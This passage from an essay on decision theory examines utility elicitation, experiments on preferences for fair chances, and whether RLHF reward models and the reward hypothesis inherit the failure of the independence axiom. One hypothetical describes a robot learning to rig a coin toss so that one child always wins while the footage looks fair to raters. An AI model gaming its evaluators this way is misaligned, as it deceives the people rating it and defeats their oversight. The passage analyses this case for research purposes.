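Each equation contains two new unknowns. For p = ¼ the right-hand side is 10, which fits the values of 11.5 and 9.5 that we used earlier, but 10 and 10 would fit as well. A hundred lotteries would give him a hundred equations with two hundred unknowns. He could solve them by assuming that the fairness bonus is the same whichever child wins, but that is an assumption about what the mother wants, which he was supposed to find out. (With pieces of news, he can combine the same outcome with different alternatives,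 so he avoids this problem.)

He might also replace each awkward outcome in his lotteries with a sum of money that she likes equally well. Gaifman and Liu consider this for the omelet and reject it, because the great attraction of Savage's theory is that it can value things other than money. They also find it unclear what it means for a sum of money to be equivalent to an omelet when the man's task is to finish cooking.

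Broome says that Bolker and Jeffrey explained that other theories determine utilities and probabilities more tightly than theirs does because those theories start from more preferences, including preferences about gambles that may be causally impossible. The extra precision therefore depends on rankings that people may be unable to give.

### Utility without a definition from preference

We need all these rankings only if we want to define utility in terms of preference. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against doing so. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, a theorem shows that we can represent her as maximising expected utility with certain numbers. It doesn't show that these numbers describe her state of mind, just as being able to represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller doesn't show that it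 is one.

Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and acts to keep Irene Adler safe. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences, which they understand as dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants to put Adler in danger but still protects her. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, which are wrong because his desires have changed. Ruling out this case would require the psychological claim that desires and preferences can't differ in this way, which the theorem doesn't prove.

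Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against such a tight connection. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk, and people often give in to temptation when they know it is against their interest. The Holmes case is far-fetched, but the mother's case supports the same conclusion. Her choices fit the values V and 2 to the power V equally well, so if one of these is correct, something other than her choices must make it correct.

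Meacham and Weisberg favour what they call a modest response. On this view, utility and degree of belief are theoretical notions that come from everyday ideas of desire and confidence, and psychologists still have to find out exactly what they are and whether they are viable at all. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek similarly treat degree of belief as a basic concept that we can't define by how a person would bet or what she prefers.

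If utility is basic in this sense, we could measure it as people measured temperature before they had a theory of heat, by using several imperfect instruments and checking them against each other. To find the utility of halving the treat, the elicitor could use lotteries between the children, which give 0.17, or comparisons between pieces of news, which give 0.75. Lotteries in which both children always get the same thing would also give 0.75, if the mother ranks them by expected utility alone. If he asked her to rate a direct gift to Abbie, halving, and a direct gift to Ben, she might answer 80, 95 and 100, which again puts halving at 0.75. He would conclude that the lotteries between the children give the wrong answer here, and her concern for fairness would explain the error. Wakker and Deneffe's objection that nothing connects ratings with expected utility would also be weaker if the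 ratings kept agreeing with other methods.

Agreement between methods doesn't fully answer the ordinalists, because the comparisons of news and the lotteries over shared outcomes both assume that an uncertain prospect is worth the average of its possibilities. If we replaced every value with 2 to the power of that value, and the average with a weighted geometric mean, all the mother's rankings would stay the same, but halving would be at 0.61. To decide between 0.61 and 0.75, we need a reason from psychology to think that people weigh possibilities by averaging, or that their ratings reflect how strongly they want things.

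## What experiments show about fair chances and fair process

All four views allow a sensible person to prefer a fair toss to any of its possible results. Economists have mostly tested for this preference by asking students to divide small sums, or chances of winning them, between themselves and a stranger. Fudenberg and Levine thought experimenters should pay more attention to lotteries of this kind.

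### Tossing for a stranger's money

In Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni's *Fairness* (2009), 92 people in Munich took part in pairs. One person in each pair could take €7.50 and leave the other with nothing, choose €5 for each of them, or let a computer pick one of these two options with equal chances. Of the 46 people who decided, 28% chose the equal split, 28% let the computer choose, and the rest took the €7.50.

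Someone who cares only about who gets how much can't strictly prefer the random option, because it always leads to one of the other two. She might choose it if she were indifferent between them, but it is unlikely that more than a quarter of the group valued €5 for a stranger at exactly €2.50 of their own money. People in the group also don't seem to have liked randomizing in general. Kircher and colleagues gave 48 other people €7.50 each and let them keep it, spend €2.50 on a coffee mug with some tea, or leave the choice to the computer. 40% bought the mug and only 6% randomized. When 60 people could keep an extra euro, give it to the German Red Cross, or randomize, 25% randomized.

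These results count against expected utility with plain outcomes. But the random option in Munich, unlike the mother's, was not the fairest one available. The equal split gave both people the same chances and the same result, so anyone who wanted only fairness would have chosen it. The random option looks more like a compromise, in which a person gives up €1.25 on average to give the stranger a 50% chance of €5.

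Saito's rule can't explain this compromise. The decider never ends up with less than the stranger, and in that range Saito's function U is linear, so both parts of his formula value the random option at exactly the average of the other two. A curved function of expected payments can explain it. Suppose someone adds her own expected payment to the square root of the other person's:

| Option | Her expected payment | The other's expected payment | Value to her |
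|---|---|---|---|
| Take €7.50 | 7.50 | 0 | 7.50 |
| Split equally | 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.24 |
| Let the computer choose | 6.25 | 2.50 | 7.83 |

The first view allows rules of this kind. The second can produce the same ranking by treating the chance the other person had as part of each outcome.

Kircher and colleagues also gave the Munich participants the Allais gambles as hypothetical questions. About 35% made choices that violate expected utility, but only one of the people who had randomized did so. Few people randomized, but the result suggests that the two patterns have different causes. Bradley and Stefánsson count it as an advantage of their theory that it handles both patterns with one method. That advantage is smaller if the people who care about fair chances are not the ones who care about missing a certain prize.

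The closest match to the mother's problem is another hypothetical question. Kircher and colleagues asked 56 people to imagine being a mother with two children and one candy, and about 95% chose to toss a coin. A mother who likes both results equally could do this without violating expected utility, so the researchers asked 101 people a version in which the candy is green, one child likes green candies and the other likes red ones. That gives the mother a reason to favour one child, yet 67% still chose the coin, and the rest gave the candy to the child who likes green. Most people therefore seem to share the mother's preference when they imagine her situation, although they gave up nothing by saying so.

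### Giving away chances to win

If only one person can win a prize, someone dividing it can share the chances of winning but not the prize. Michal Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec studied this case in an experiment with 128 people in Amsterdam in 2007 (reprinted in Le Lec, 2019, *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*). In each round, a decider divided ten tokens between herself and another person. In the rounds where both could get up to €20, each token was worth either €2 or a 10% chance of €20. Sometimes the two people had separate draws, so both or neither could win, and sometimes a single draw gave the prize to exactly one of them.

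A person who looks only at final payments, and would rather win than lose, should keep all her tokens when only one person can win. A person who looks only at expected payments should give the same number of tokens whether there is one draw or two. Neither prediction fits the results. About half of the deciders were completely selfish, but 35 gave something away when tokens were money. With equal prizes, these 35 gave an average of 2.43 tokens when tokens were money, 1.98 when the draws were separate, and 1.34 when only one person could win.

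Krawczyk and Le Lec then looked at each person's choices separately. The choices of 32% fitted only a concern for fair chances, 15% only a concern for fair results, 25% both, and 28% neither. This favours a theory that allows for both kinds of fairness, but a few people may have given a token or two just to make a good impression.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, report similar behaviour among 152 students at the University of Maryland. Of the 76 who decided, 43% gave away some of their chance of a $10 prize that only one person could win. The average gift was 18 of 100 tokens, not significantly less than the 21 they gave when the tokens were worth money.

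Under Saito's rule, people either keep the whole chance of a single prize or share it equally. In Maryland, 16% gave exactly half, but 27% gave some other amount above zero, which is a problem for the rule. A curved rule, such as Epstein and Segal's, allows these intermediate gifts.

Brock and colleagues conclude that people care about results as well as chances, mainly because deciders gave less when only the recipient faced a risk. Krawczyk and Le Lec dispute this in a 2016 comment. A decider who cared only about fair chances might still give less if she thought a 1% chance of $10 was worth less to the recipient than ten cents. Freundt and Lange (2017) also warn that risk aversion may have a large effect on giving. Another problem is that recipients in Maryland learned only what they had earned. A recipient who got nothing couldn't tell whether the decider had been selfish or the draw unlucky,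 so it was easier for deciders to be selfish in the risky tasks. Recipients in Amsterdam did learn the decision, so that experiment is the better evidence for a mixture of motives.

Both experiments paid for only one round, picked at random. As Li and colleagues argue about this way of paying, someone who cares about overall chances may not treat each round as if it were the only one. Krawczyk and Le Lec made it harder to balance rounds against each other by not describing later rounds in advance. The Munich deciders made only one choice between themselves and the stranger for real money, so this problem doesn't affect their answers.

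### Accepting an unfavourable result

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, studied recipients. One of their games was an ultimatum game, in which one player makes a proposal and both get nothing if the other rejects it. According to Kircher and colleagues' summary, people were equally likely to accept a proposal that favoured the proposer whether the proposer could have chosen a fair procedure or a fair division. They accepted such proposals more often when a fair random draw, rather than a person, had made them. The working-paper version, *Fair Procedures. Evidence from Games Involving Lotteries*, reports a similar result for a different game and concludes that an unbiased random procedure can replace an unbiased division.

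When the responder decides whether to accept a division, she already knows what she will get. If she would accept it from a random draw but reject it from a person, she must care how it came about. The second view can count how it came about as part of the outcome, and the fourth can explain her choice by what else the proposer could have done. A supporter of the first view would need Machina's principle that past chances still count. But the responder may just want to punish a selfish proposer, and after a random draw there is nobody to punish. In that case she cares about the proposer's intentions, not about having had a fair chance.

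### Changing a fair lottery halfway

The mother in Machina's example refuses to toss again because Ben has had his chance. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people stand by a fair lottery as she does. In total, 702 people in San Diego took part across all versions of the experiment.

In one experiment, a draw from twenty tickets determined which of two poor Kenyan families would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already allotted ten tickets, for example eight to family A and two to family B, and the participant allotted the other ten. Most people balanced the totals, in this case by giving two tickets to A and eight to B. The experimenters then told some of them that the winning ticket was one of the ten they had allotted, without saying which, and unexpectedly let them change their allotment.

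Among the 239 people in the four main groups, the most common pattern, seen in 44% of cases, was to balance the totals first and then switch to five tickets each. People balanced the totals and did not switch in only 17% of cases. But switching makes the whole lottery unfair. In the example, it raises A's overall chance from 50% to ½ × 8/10 + ½ × 5/10 = 65%.

Indifference can't explain these choices. Andreoni and colleagues offered 72 other people a larger donation if they would give all ten of their tickets to the family they had treated less favourably. In 75% of cases people refused an extra ten cents, and in 47% they refused an extra $5, even though the $5 would have raised the donation by half. Refusing cost them nothing, but it meant less money for a poor family.

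People who switch may want the lottery to be fair overall but give in to temptation once they know more. If so, they should want to rule out switching in advance. Andreoni and colleagues gave 72 people this option after four practice rounds. Among those who had twice switched from balanced totals to an even split, only 17% wanted to give up the chance to switch, and more than half wanted to keep it. People who had never changed their allotment were the most eager to commit themselves, possibly because they didn't want to enter the allotment again.

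Another 46 people had to give instructions before they learned anything about the winning ticket. Most had first balanced the totals, but 57% of their instructions were to split the tickets evenly if the winner was one of theirs. Since an allotment already determines who wins with each ticket, this instruction replaces one lottery with another. People chose the fair lottery when asked about all twenty tickets and a less fair one when asked about ten of them, although they had learned nothing new in between. No ranking that depends only on the families' final chances fits both answers.

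Andreoni and colleagues think most people followed a simple rule, such as treating both families equally whenever chance had put one ahead. Several participants said they had used the same reasoning both times. Some may have failed to work out the overall chances, but a simpler task in which people divided the prize money produced a similar pattern, so confusion probably doesn't fully explain the results.

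This counts against Machina's reply as a description of what most people do, though the reply may still be good advice. Bradley and Stefánsson's theory has a similar difficulty if the mother considers every way the draw could have gone, but it can fit the switch if she considers only the draws that are still possible. The second view can also fit the switch if the outcome includes whether she treated both sides equally each time she acted. But a mother who followed that rule mechanically would toss again after Abbie won.

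### Other reasons to choose at random

People might also randomize to avoid responsibility, as Kircher and colleagues acknowledge. Or they may find it harder to weigh their own gain against a stranger's than to decide whether to buy a mug. These explanations could account for the Munich results, but they fit the experiment with Kenyan families less well. Someone who wanted to avoid a difficult decision could have given each family five of her tickets from the start. In one of the main groups, people instead chose the uneven split that balanced the totals in about two thirds of their first allotments.

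Andreoni and colleagues raise another possibility, that people give a half-chance more than half the weight of a certainty. People would then like dividing the tickets even if they didn't care about fair chances as such. Further tests suggest that some participants may have been like this.

Some random choices have nothing to do with other people. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people randomize in every kind of task studied, even when one option is plainly better. An intervention changed this behaviour in some of these people, so their randomizing was probably a mistake. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) compared three explanations of why people mix lotteries: they like mixtures, they choose with some random error, or they are unsure what they prefer. Fewer than 15% of the observations fitted a real preference for mixtures.

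Given these findings, it is risky to treat every coin toss as a sign that someone prefers fairness. The 6% who randomized over the mug give a rough idea of how much of the 28% in Munich might be error, but a harder choice could produce more errors. The refusals of a larger donation are stronger evidence of a preference for fairness, because random error alone would not explain why people so often turned down an extra $5.

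### The coin as an answer

Suppose an elicitor asks people which child should get the green candy and doesn't offer a coin toss. Those who would have chosen the coin toss have to name a child, and most would presumably name the one who likes green. The elicitor would record the same answer from them as from people who think giving the candy directly to that child is best.

If he added "toss a coin" to the possible answers, he would see that some people choose it, but not why. A person may choose the coin because she is indifferent, can't decide or thinks a toss is fair. To separate these reasons, he can make one of the direct gifts slightly better, much as Andreoni and colleagues did with the donation. An indifferent person should then choose the better gift. Our mother values the toss at 11 and a direct gift to Ben at 10, so she would keep choosing the toss until the gift to Ben improved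 by more than 1.

This test doesn't identify people who can't decide, because a small improvement may not make the comparison easier. The elicitor could ask them how sure they are, or whether they would mind if someone else chose for them. A person who only wants to avoid responsibility should be happy to let someone else pick a child, while one who values a fair chance should still want the coin flip.

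The timing of the question also matters. When Andreoni and colleagues told people from the start that the winning ticket was one of theirs, the share of allotments that balanced the totals was 34 percentage points lower than when people chose without this information. An elicitor who measured the value of a fair chance with one version would poorly predict choices in the other.

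## Whether reward learning from comparisons inherits the failure

Engineers who train AI systems have much the same task as the elicitor. They need numbers for how good a system's outputs are, and they get them by asking human raters to compare outputs. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A rater first compares two items. Each may be a language model's answer to a question, or a trajectory, which is the full record of what an AI agent observed and did in one episode. The engineers then fit a reward model, a function that gives every item a score r. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater picks A over B depends on the difference between the scores:

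P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The log-odds of picking A therefore equal r(A) − r(B). If A scores 2 points more than B, raters pick A 88% of the time. The engineers choose the scores that make the raters' actual answers most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

log L(r) = Σ log σ(r(picked item) − r(rejected item))

with one term for each comparison. Finally, they train a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to earn the highest expected score. They usually add a penalty for straying from the model they started with.

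Engineers never ask raters about lotteries, so they never ask about an impossible one. But when they train the policy, they average scores weighted by probability, which makes sense only if the sizes of the differences between scores are meaningful.

### A scale made from wavering

In the Bradley–Terry model, those sizes come from how often raters waver or disagree. Suppose a robot hands out the treat, and the mother compares short films of it many times. She picks halving over a direct gift to Abbie 82% of the time, a direct gift to Ben over halving 62% of the time, and a direct gift to Ben over one to Abbie 88% of the time. The log-odds are 1.5, 0.5 and 2, which puts halving at 0.75 on a scale from Abbie's gift at 0 to Ben's at 1. That is the correct value, whereas von Neumann's method gave 0.17. The films contain no lotteries, so her concern for fair chances can't distort the scale.

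The method doesn't depend on the shape of σ. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, lets the link between score differences and choices be an unknown increasing function. If raters compare a rich enough variety of answers, with at least three per question, their choice frequencies still determine the scores up to a common unit and a separate zero for each question. Roughly, if two pairs of answers split raters in the same proportion, their score differences must be equal, so we can mark off equal steps in score, as Wakker and Deneffe did for utility with gambles.

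All this assumes that how consistently the mother chooses depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose she also compares a treat in a clean wrapper with the same treat in a torn one. She hardly cares about the wrapper, but she picks the clean one 98% of the time because nothing else differs. The log-odds are 3.9, so the reward model penalizes a torn wrapper much more than giving the treat to Abbie instead of halving it. A robot trained on these scores would accept a large risk of the wrong allotment to avoid tearing the wrapper.

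Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make this objection using the example of two flaws, a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. Raters would almost always prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two corrections as equally important. Engineers could detect this problem by asking raters to choose between the two improvements. But real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, and raters compare answers to the same question, not improvements to answers to different questions.

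*ResponseRank* (2025) defends the usual practice in its appendix, arguing that if the learned differences preserved only the order of answers, training would probably struggle to produce policies that work well on new cases. This is some evidence that the scores carry information about strength of preference. It is weaker evidence that they are right for weighing risks, since a policy can often work well as long as the scores identify the best answer.

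Economists have long asked whether the same utility scale can measure differences in preference and represent choices between lotteries. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe the philosopher Patrick Suppes's attempt to connect choices with a utility function for differences in preference. *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice* gives the conditions under which such a function and von Neumann and Morgenstern's form the same interval scale. The two functions may differ if those conditions don't hold, and a good fit to raters' choices between risk-free outcomes can't show that they agree.

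Someone could instead fit a noisy model to choices between real lotteries. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) assumes that a person compares expected utilities, each with a random error added. It cites evidence that risky choices are only about 75–85% consistent. Its method is for money, and it would have von Neumann's problem if we applied it to the treat. With the amount of noise in the films, the mother would pick a fair toss over a direct gift to Ben 73% of the time. Expected utility over plain outcomes allows at most 50%, so the model would have to treat the excess as error.

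### Many raters and one score

Reward models usually combine answers from many people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that many noisy answers from one person would reveal her utilities, if she follows the Bradley–Terry model, but that answers pooled from different people don't reveal their average utility. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 6. Raters then pick A 51% of the time, so A gets the higher score, although B is better by 1.1 points on average. (This average assumes that we can compare different people's points, which von Neumann's method doesn't allow.)

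*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore warns that such a score can act as a hidden social welfare function, weighing people against each other in a way that no one decided on.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters directly how large an improvement is. Five raters gave over 25,000 statements of how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. To test the method, Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of models that differed on only three questions and asked raters separately which model they preferred. Across 401 cases, training on the amounts favoured the model the rater preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices between answers. The raters never paid, and the method assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to them. But it doesn't need lotteries or rely on raters wavering between answers. If the mother would pay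 $1.50 to have the treat halved instead of given to Abbie, and $2 to have it given to Ben instead, halving is again at 0.75.

### What the record leaves out

A reward model's scores can reflect only what raters see and what its inputs record. Suppose each film starts when the robot hands over the treat, so the mother has to guess whether there was a toss. If she has the same beliefs about the robot as she had about the grandmother, she values Ben's getting the whole treat at 10.5 and Abbie's getting it at 9, because either child could have won the treat or been given it directly. A policy trained on these scores gives Ben the treat every time. The reward model still scores each gift at 10.5, although every gift is now direct and worth only 10 to her. In Jeffrey's theory, the value she places on the news that Ben got the treat would fall as she learned what the robot does, but the reward model's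 scores stay the same until someone collects new comparisons.

Longer films would solve this problem if the reward model's inputs also included the toss. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, represent each person's utility as a weighted sum of features of a question and an answer. If someone's utility isn't a weighted sum of an outcome's plain attributes, the researchers add features until it is, which is the engineering equivalent of redescribing outcomes.

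Some facts about fairness are still hard to capture on film. If the robot learns to throw the coin so that it always lands tails, the film may look exactly like one of a fair toss that Ben won. The mother would give that film a score of 12, but she would value what happened at 10 if she knew that Abbie had no chance. A rater who watched a hundred films together would notice that Ben always won, but a rater who compares two at a time may not.

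### A coin in the world and a coin in the policy

Let P(τ) be the probability that a policy produces trajectory τ. Its expected reward is

J = Σ P(τ) r(τ)

This is linear in the probabilities. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of fixed policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't be higher than the best of them. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that an optimal fixed policy always exists if the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. An agent that can't, and has no memory, may do better by acting at random, but only because this leads to better results. (According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best policy may also have to be random when an agent has several objectives.)

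Even so, a robot can learn to toss a coin if the films show everything it does and the reward model's scores match the mother's values.

| What the robot does | What the record shows | Expected reward | Worth to the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the treat to Ben | A direct gift to Ben | 10 | 10 |
| Tosses a fair coin and abides by it | A toss, then a gift to the winner | 11 | 11 |
| Picks a child by an even random draw inside its policy | A direct gift to one of the children | 9 | 11, if she accepts the draw as fair |
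| Throws a coin so that Ben always wins | A toss, then a gift to Ben | 12 | 10 |

In the second row, the policy is deterministic. The robot always tosses the coin and obeys it, and the randomness comes from the world. The coin toss therefore appears in the trajectory, where raters can reward it. In the third row, the children have the same chances, but each trajectory looks like an ordinary direct gift and is scored as one. Training would therefore remove this random draw even if the mother thought it perfectly fair.

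The same applies to language models. If a parent asks a model which child should get a treat, and the model answers "Ben" half the time and "Abbie" half the time, each rater sees only one name. If the model instead calls a random number generator and prints the result, the draw becomes part of the answer. Engineers can therefore replace hidden randomness in the policy with a draw that raters can see, as long as the model can't secretly ignore the result or redraw until it gets a particular name.

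### Why trained models still give random outputs

Language models often give different answers to the same question even after training to maximise reward. One reason is the penalty for straying from the base model, the model the engineers started with. With this penalty, they maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the base model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far π has moved from π₀. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy is

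π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

This multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Any answer the base model might give keeps some probability, however low its reward.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to name either child, and the scores are 10 for Ben and 8 for Abbie. With β = 1, the trained model names Ben 88% of the time, as often as the mother picked him in her comparisons. The policy's randomness here comes only from the inconsistency in her choices. With β = 4, the model names Ben 62% of the time, although nobody's view of fairness has changed.

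Suppose the mother is impartial and scores both direct gifts at 9. If the base model names Ben 90% of the time, the trained model does too, whatever β is. Without the penalty, even chances earn the same expected reward as any others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies often settle on a few of many equally rewarded trajectories, so a robot trained without the penalty might always give the treat to the same child.

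The penalty can also work against fairness. If "toss a coin" is a third possible answer with a score of 11, and the base model gives all three answers equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model recommends the toss only about 71% of the time and names a child the rest of the time.

The penalty partly resembles the mother's fairness bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalty equals a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, plus a term that depends on the base model. That term is constant if the base model gives two answers equal probability. Like 8p(1−p), the entropy bonus is zero when one answer is certain and largest when both are equally likely. If β is about 2.9, the entropy bonus has a maximum of 2, the same as the mother's bonus, and the best policy gives Ben a chance of two thirds, close to the 5/8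 she prefers.

But the entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over outputs whether or not this gives anyone a fairer chance, so the policy would earn the same bonus for varying the colour of the napkin. Pitis gives an example with 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The policy with the entropy bonus gives one of the paraphrases 91% of the time. If those ten are different ways of saying "give it to Ben" and the eleventh names Abbie, Ben gets a 91% chance because there are more ways to word his answer.

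Pitis also points out that the entropy bonus violates independence, because it makes a random choice worth more than the average of its results. To reconcile the two, Pitis applies independence only to chance in the world and proposes different axioms for an agent's choices. One requires the relative probability of two actions to depend only on the difference in their values. Another requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. Pitis also requires that better actions be more likely and that improving an option never make the agent worse off. If there are at least three actions, these requirements together lead to the exponential rule and the entropy bonus. The bonus is then the value to the agent of being able to choose. Pitis admits that the axioms don't explain why being able to choose is valuable, and the mother cares about her children's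 chances rather than the robot's options.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out what conditions someone's preferences must meet for this to be true. They consider preferences over probability distributions on histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions.

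Their first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. They need no separate reduction axiom, because a lottery over distributions is itself a distribution. A person satisfies these axioms if and only if that person ranks every distribution by the expected value of some utility function u over whole histories.

This already allows a reward for each step, namely the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far. But such a reward may depend on everything that happened before. For a reward that depends only on the current step, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it says that for any step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

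u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

for all A and B. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it or create one where there was none. The axiom itself doesn't mention utilities. If γ(t) is 1, for example, it says that an even chance of "t, then A" or B is as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or A.

Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold if and only if there are rewards r and discounts γ for which

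u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h, with the expected value of u ranking all distributions. The reward is unique except for its unit.

The impartial mother violates the fifth axiom. Without a toss, she values giving the treat to Abbie and giving it to Ben equally, at 9. After a fair coin lands on heads, Abbie's side, giving it to Abbie is worth 11 and giving it to Ben anyway is worth 9. The toss has turned a difference of 0 into a difference of 2, and multiplying by γ can't do that. Bowling and colleagues mention a similar case, in which someone dislikes variation in her total reward, so her best second choice depends on how lucky she was with the first. The solution is to carry the relevant part of the past forward, for example by recording at the handover which child the coin picked. Reward models that score whole trajectories or answers don't need the fifth axiom.

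The first four axioms are harder to satisfy because they cover every distribution over histories, including those no environment could produce. Suppose a history records only that the coin landed on tails and Ben got the treat. A two-tailed coin makes this history certain, and the mother then values it at 10 because Abbie has no chance. She values a guaranteed heads, with the treat going to Abbie, at 8. But an even mixture of the two histories is a fair toss, which she values at 11, so she violates independence. If the history also records that the coin was fair, the impossible lotteries return, because completeness then requires her to rank a fair toss that Ben is certain to win.

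This matters less in a single environment with a fair coin that the robot can't control. Scores of 10 and 12 for the results of the toss rank every fixed policy correctly there, and the impossible distributions never come up. The scores become wrong if the robot moves to a setting where it can influence the coin.

Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies are equally good if they produce the same distribution of histories. This excludes goals that depend on what an agent would do in situations it never reaches. It also means that someone who values an even draw inside the policy violates independence, because she must prefer a mixture of two direct gifts to either gift alone.

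### How far the failure carries over

The best argument that reward learning inherits the failure concerns the last step, in which engineers maximise expected reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that expected reward can represent a developer's ranking of whole language models if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Engineers therefore rely on independence even though they never ask about a lottery. If a developer prefers a model that names each child half the time to both a model that always names Ben and one that always names Abbie, no scores for the two answers can represent that preference.

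The problem also affects attempts to treat many people fairly. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, the total welfare of everyone affected by a model is a linear function of the model's average effects, so there is always a best model that gives a fixed answer to each question. They use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up people's utilities, so Diamond's objection applies directly to their framework. If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, a model that picks each half the time scores no higher than one that always picks the same patient. Richer features don't help, because they describe the question and the answer but not how often the model gives that answer. The paper does study random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide, but it does so because nobody gains by lying about what they want.

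Engineers, however, need a policy that does well in the situations it will face, not a definition of utility, and they can often get such a policy without ranking anything impossible. Raters can also judge a chance process as a whole. If a parent asks a chatbot who should get the treat, "toss a coin" is a complete answer, and raters can score it directly at 11. Nobody has to derive this score from the values of the two possible results, so training requires no assumption about how the mother combines them.

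With films of single episodes, the policy's training does combine their scores, so errors in the noise-based scale can determine whether the robot is fair. Suppose direct gifts score 10 for Ben and 8 for Abbie, and a fair toss adds b points whichever child wins. The toss has an expected reward of 9 + b, so the robot will toss only if b is greater than 1. For that, raters must pick the film with the toss over a film of a direct gift to the same child more than 73% of the time. If they often overlook the coin and pick the toss film only 62% of the time, b is 0.5, and the robot will give the treat directly to Ben even if every rater would prefer a toss.

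## Other axioms on which reward learning could rest

Engineers who train a policy to maximise expected reward rely on the independence axiom. They can keep the axiom and record more about each episode, or they can drop it and judge a policy by everything it might do. Researchers have proposed several versions of both approaches, and a few that change something else.

### Scoring whole histories

Most training methods use Markovian rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Fairness often depends on earlier steps too. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, give the example of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B gets none for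 the first two months.

They therefore score whole histories. A status function records how well each person has done so far, a welfare function turns these records into one number, and a further rule sets when to check that number and how to combine the results. An agent that follows such a score needs a memory. They prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status function takes finitely many values and a machine with finitely many states could compute it. A finite memory is therefore not enough for a count of treats that can grow forever. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) gives older events less weight, which keeps the memory bounded. If a treat loses a tenth of its weight each day, a child who gets one daily never has a total above 10.

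In one of Alamdari and colleagues' simulations, a shop bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers who come and go. The score is the sum of log(1 + doughnuts received) over the customers, which favours equal shares. Their algorithm stores how many doughnuts each customer has received, and after each real step it also computes what the same step would have led to if those counts had been different. It learned to share more fairly than similar agents with other kinds of memory.

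With two treats on successive days, the same score gives 1.39 if Abbie and Ben take turns and 1.10 if one child gets both. Tossing a coin each day averages 1.24, so a policy with memory can score higher than coin tosses when there are several treats. But a single treat scores 0.69 whoever gets it, and a policy's score is the average over the histories it may produce, so the mother's toss scores no better than a direct gift. To reward the toss, the engineers would have to include it in the status function. This is redescription again, and it still doesn't capture a random draw made inside the policy.

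*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a different reason for rewards to depend on the past. Suppose an agent values a day of play at 0.5 and a day of work at 0.3, but each day of delay halves the value of play and reduces the value of work by only a tenth. Working forever is worth 3.0, and playing today and then working forever is worth 3.2, so the agent plays today. It faces the same choice every day, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.0.

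The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step, which takes one extra number per objective. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. Epstein and Segal similarly change the children's weights after the toss. But Pitis uses Harsanyi's theorem to combine the objectives, so an impartial agent of this kind would still have no reason to toss a coin.

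Pitis also doubts that preferences between histories should satisfy independence, because people often consider what else could have happened when they judge a history. He instead starts from preferences between prospects, which are everything that may follow from a situation under a given policy. He keeps independence for lotteries over prospects, but engineers who compare whole policies could drop it.

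### Ranking whole policies

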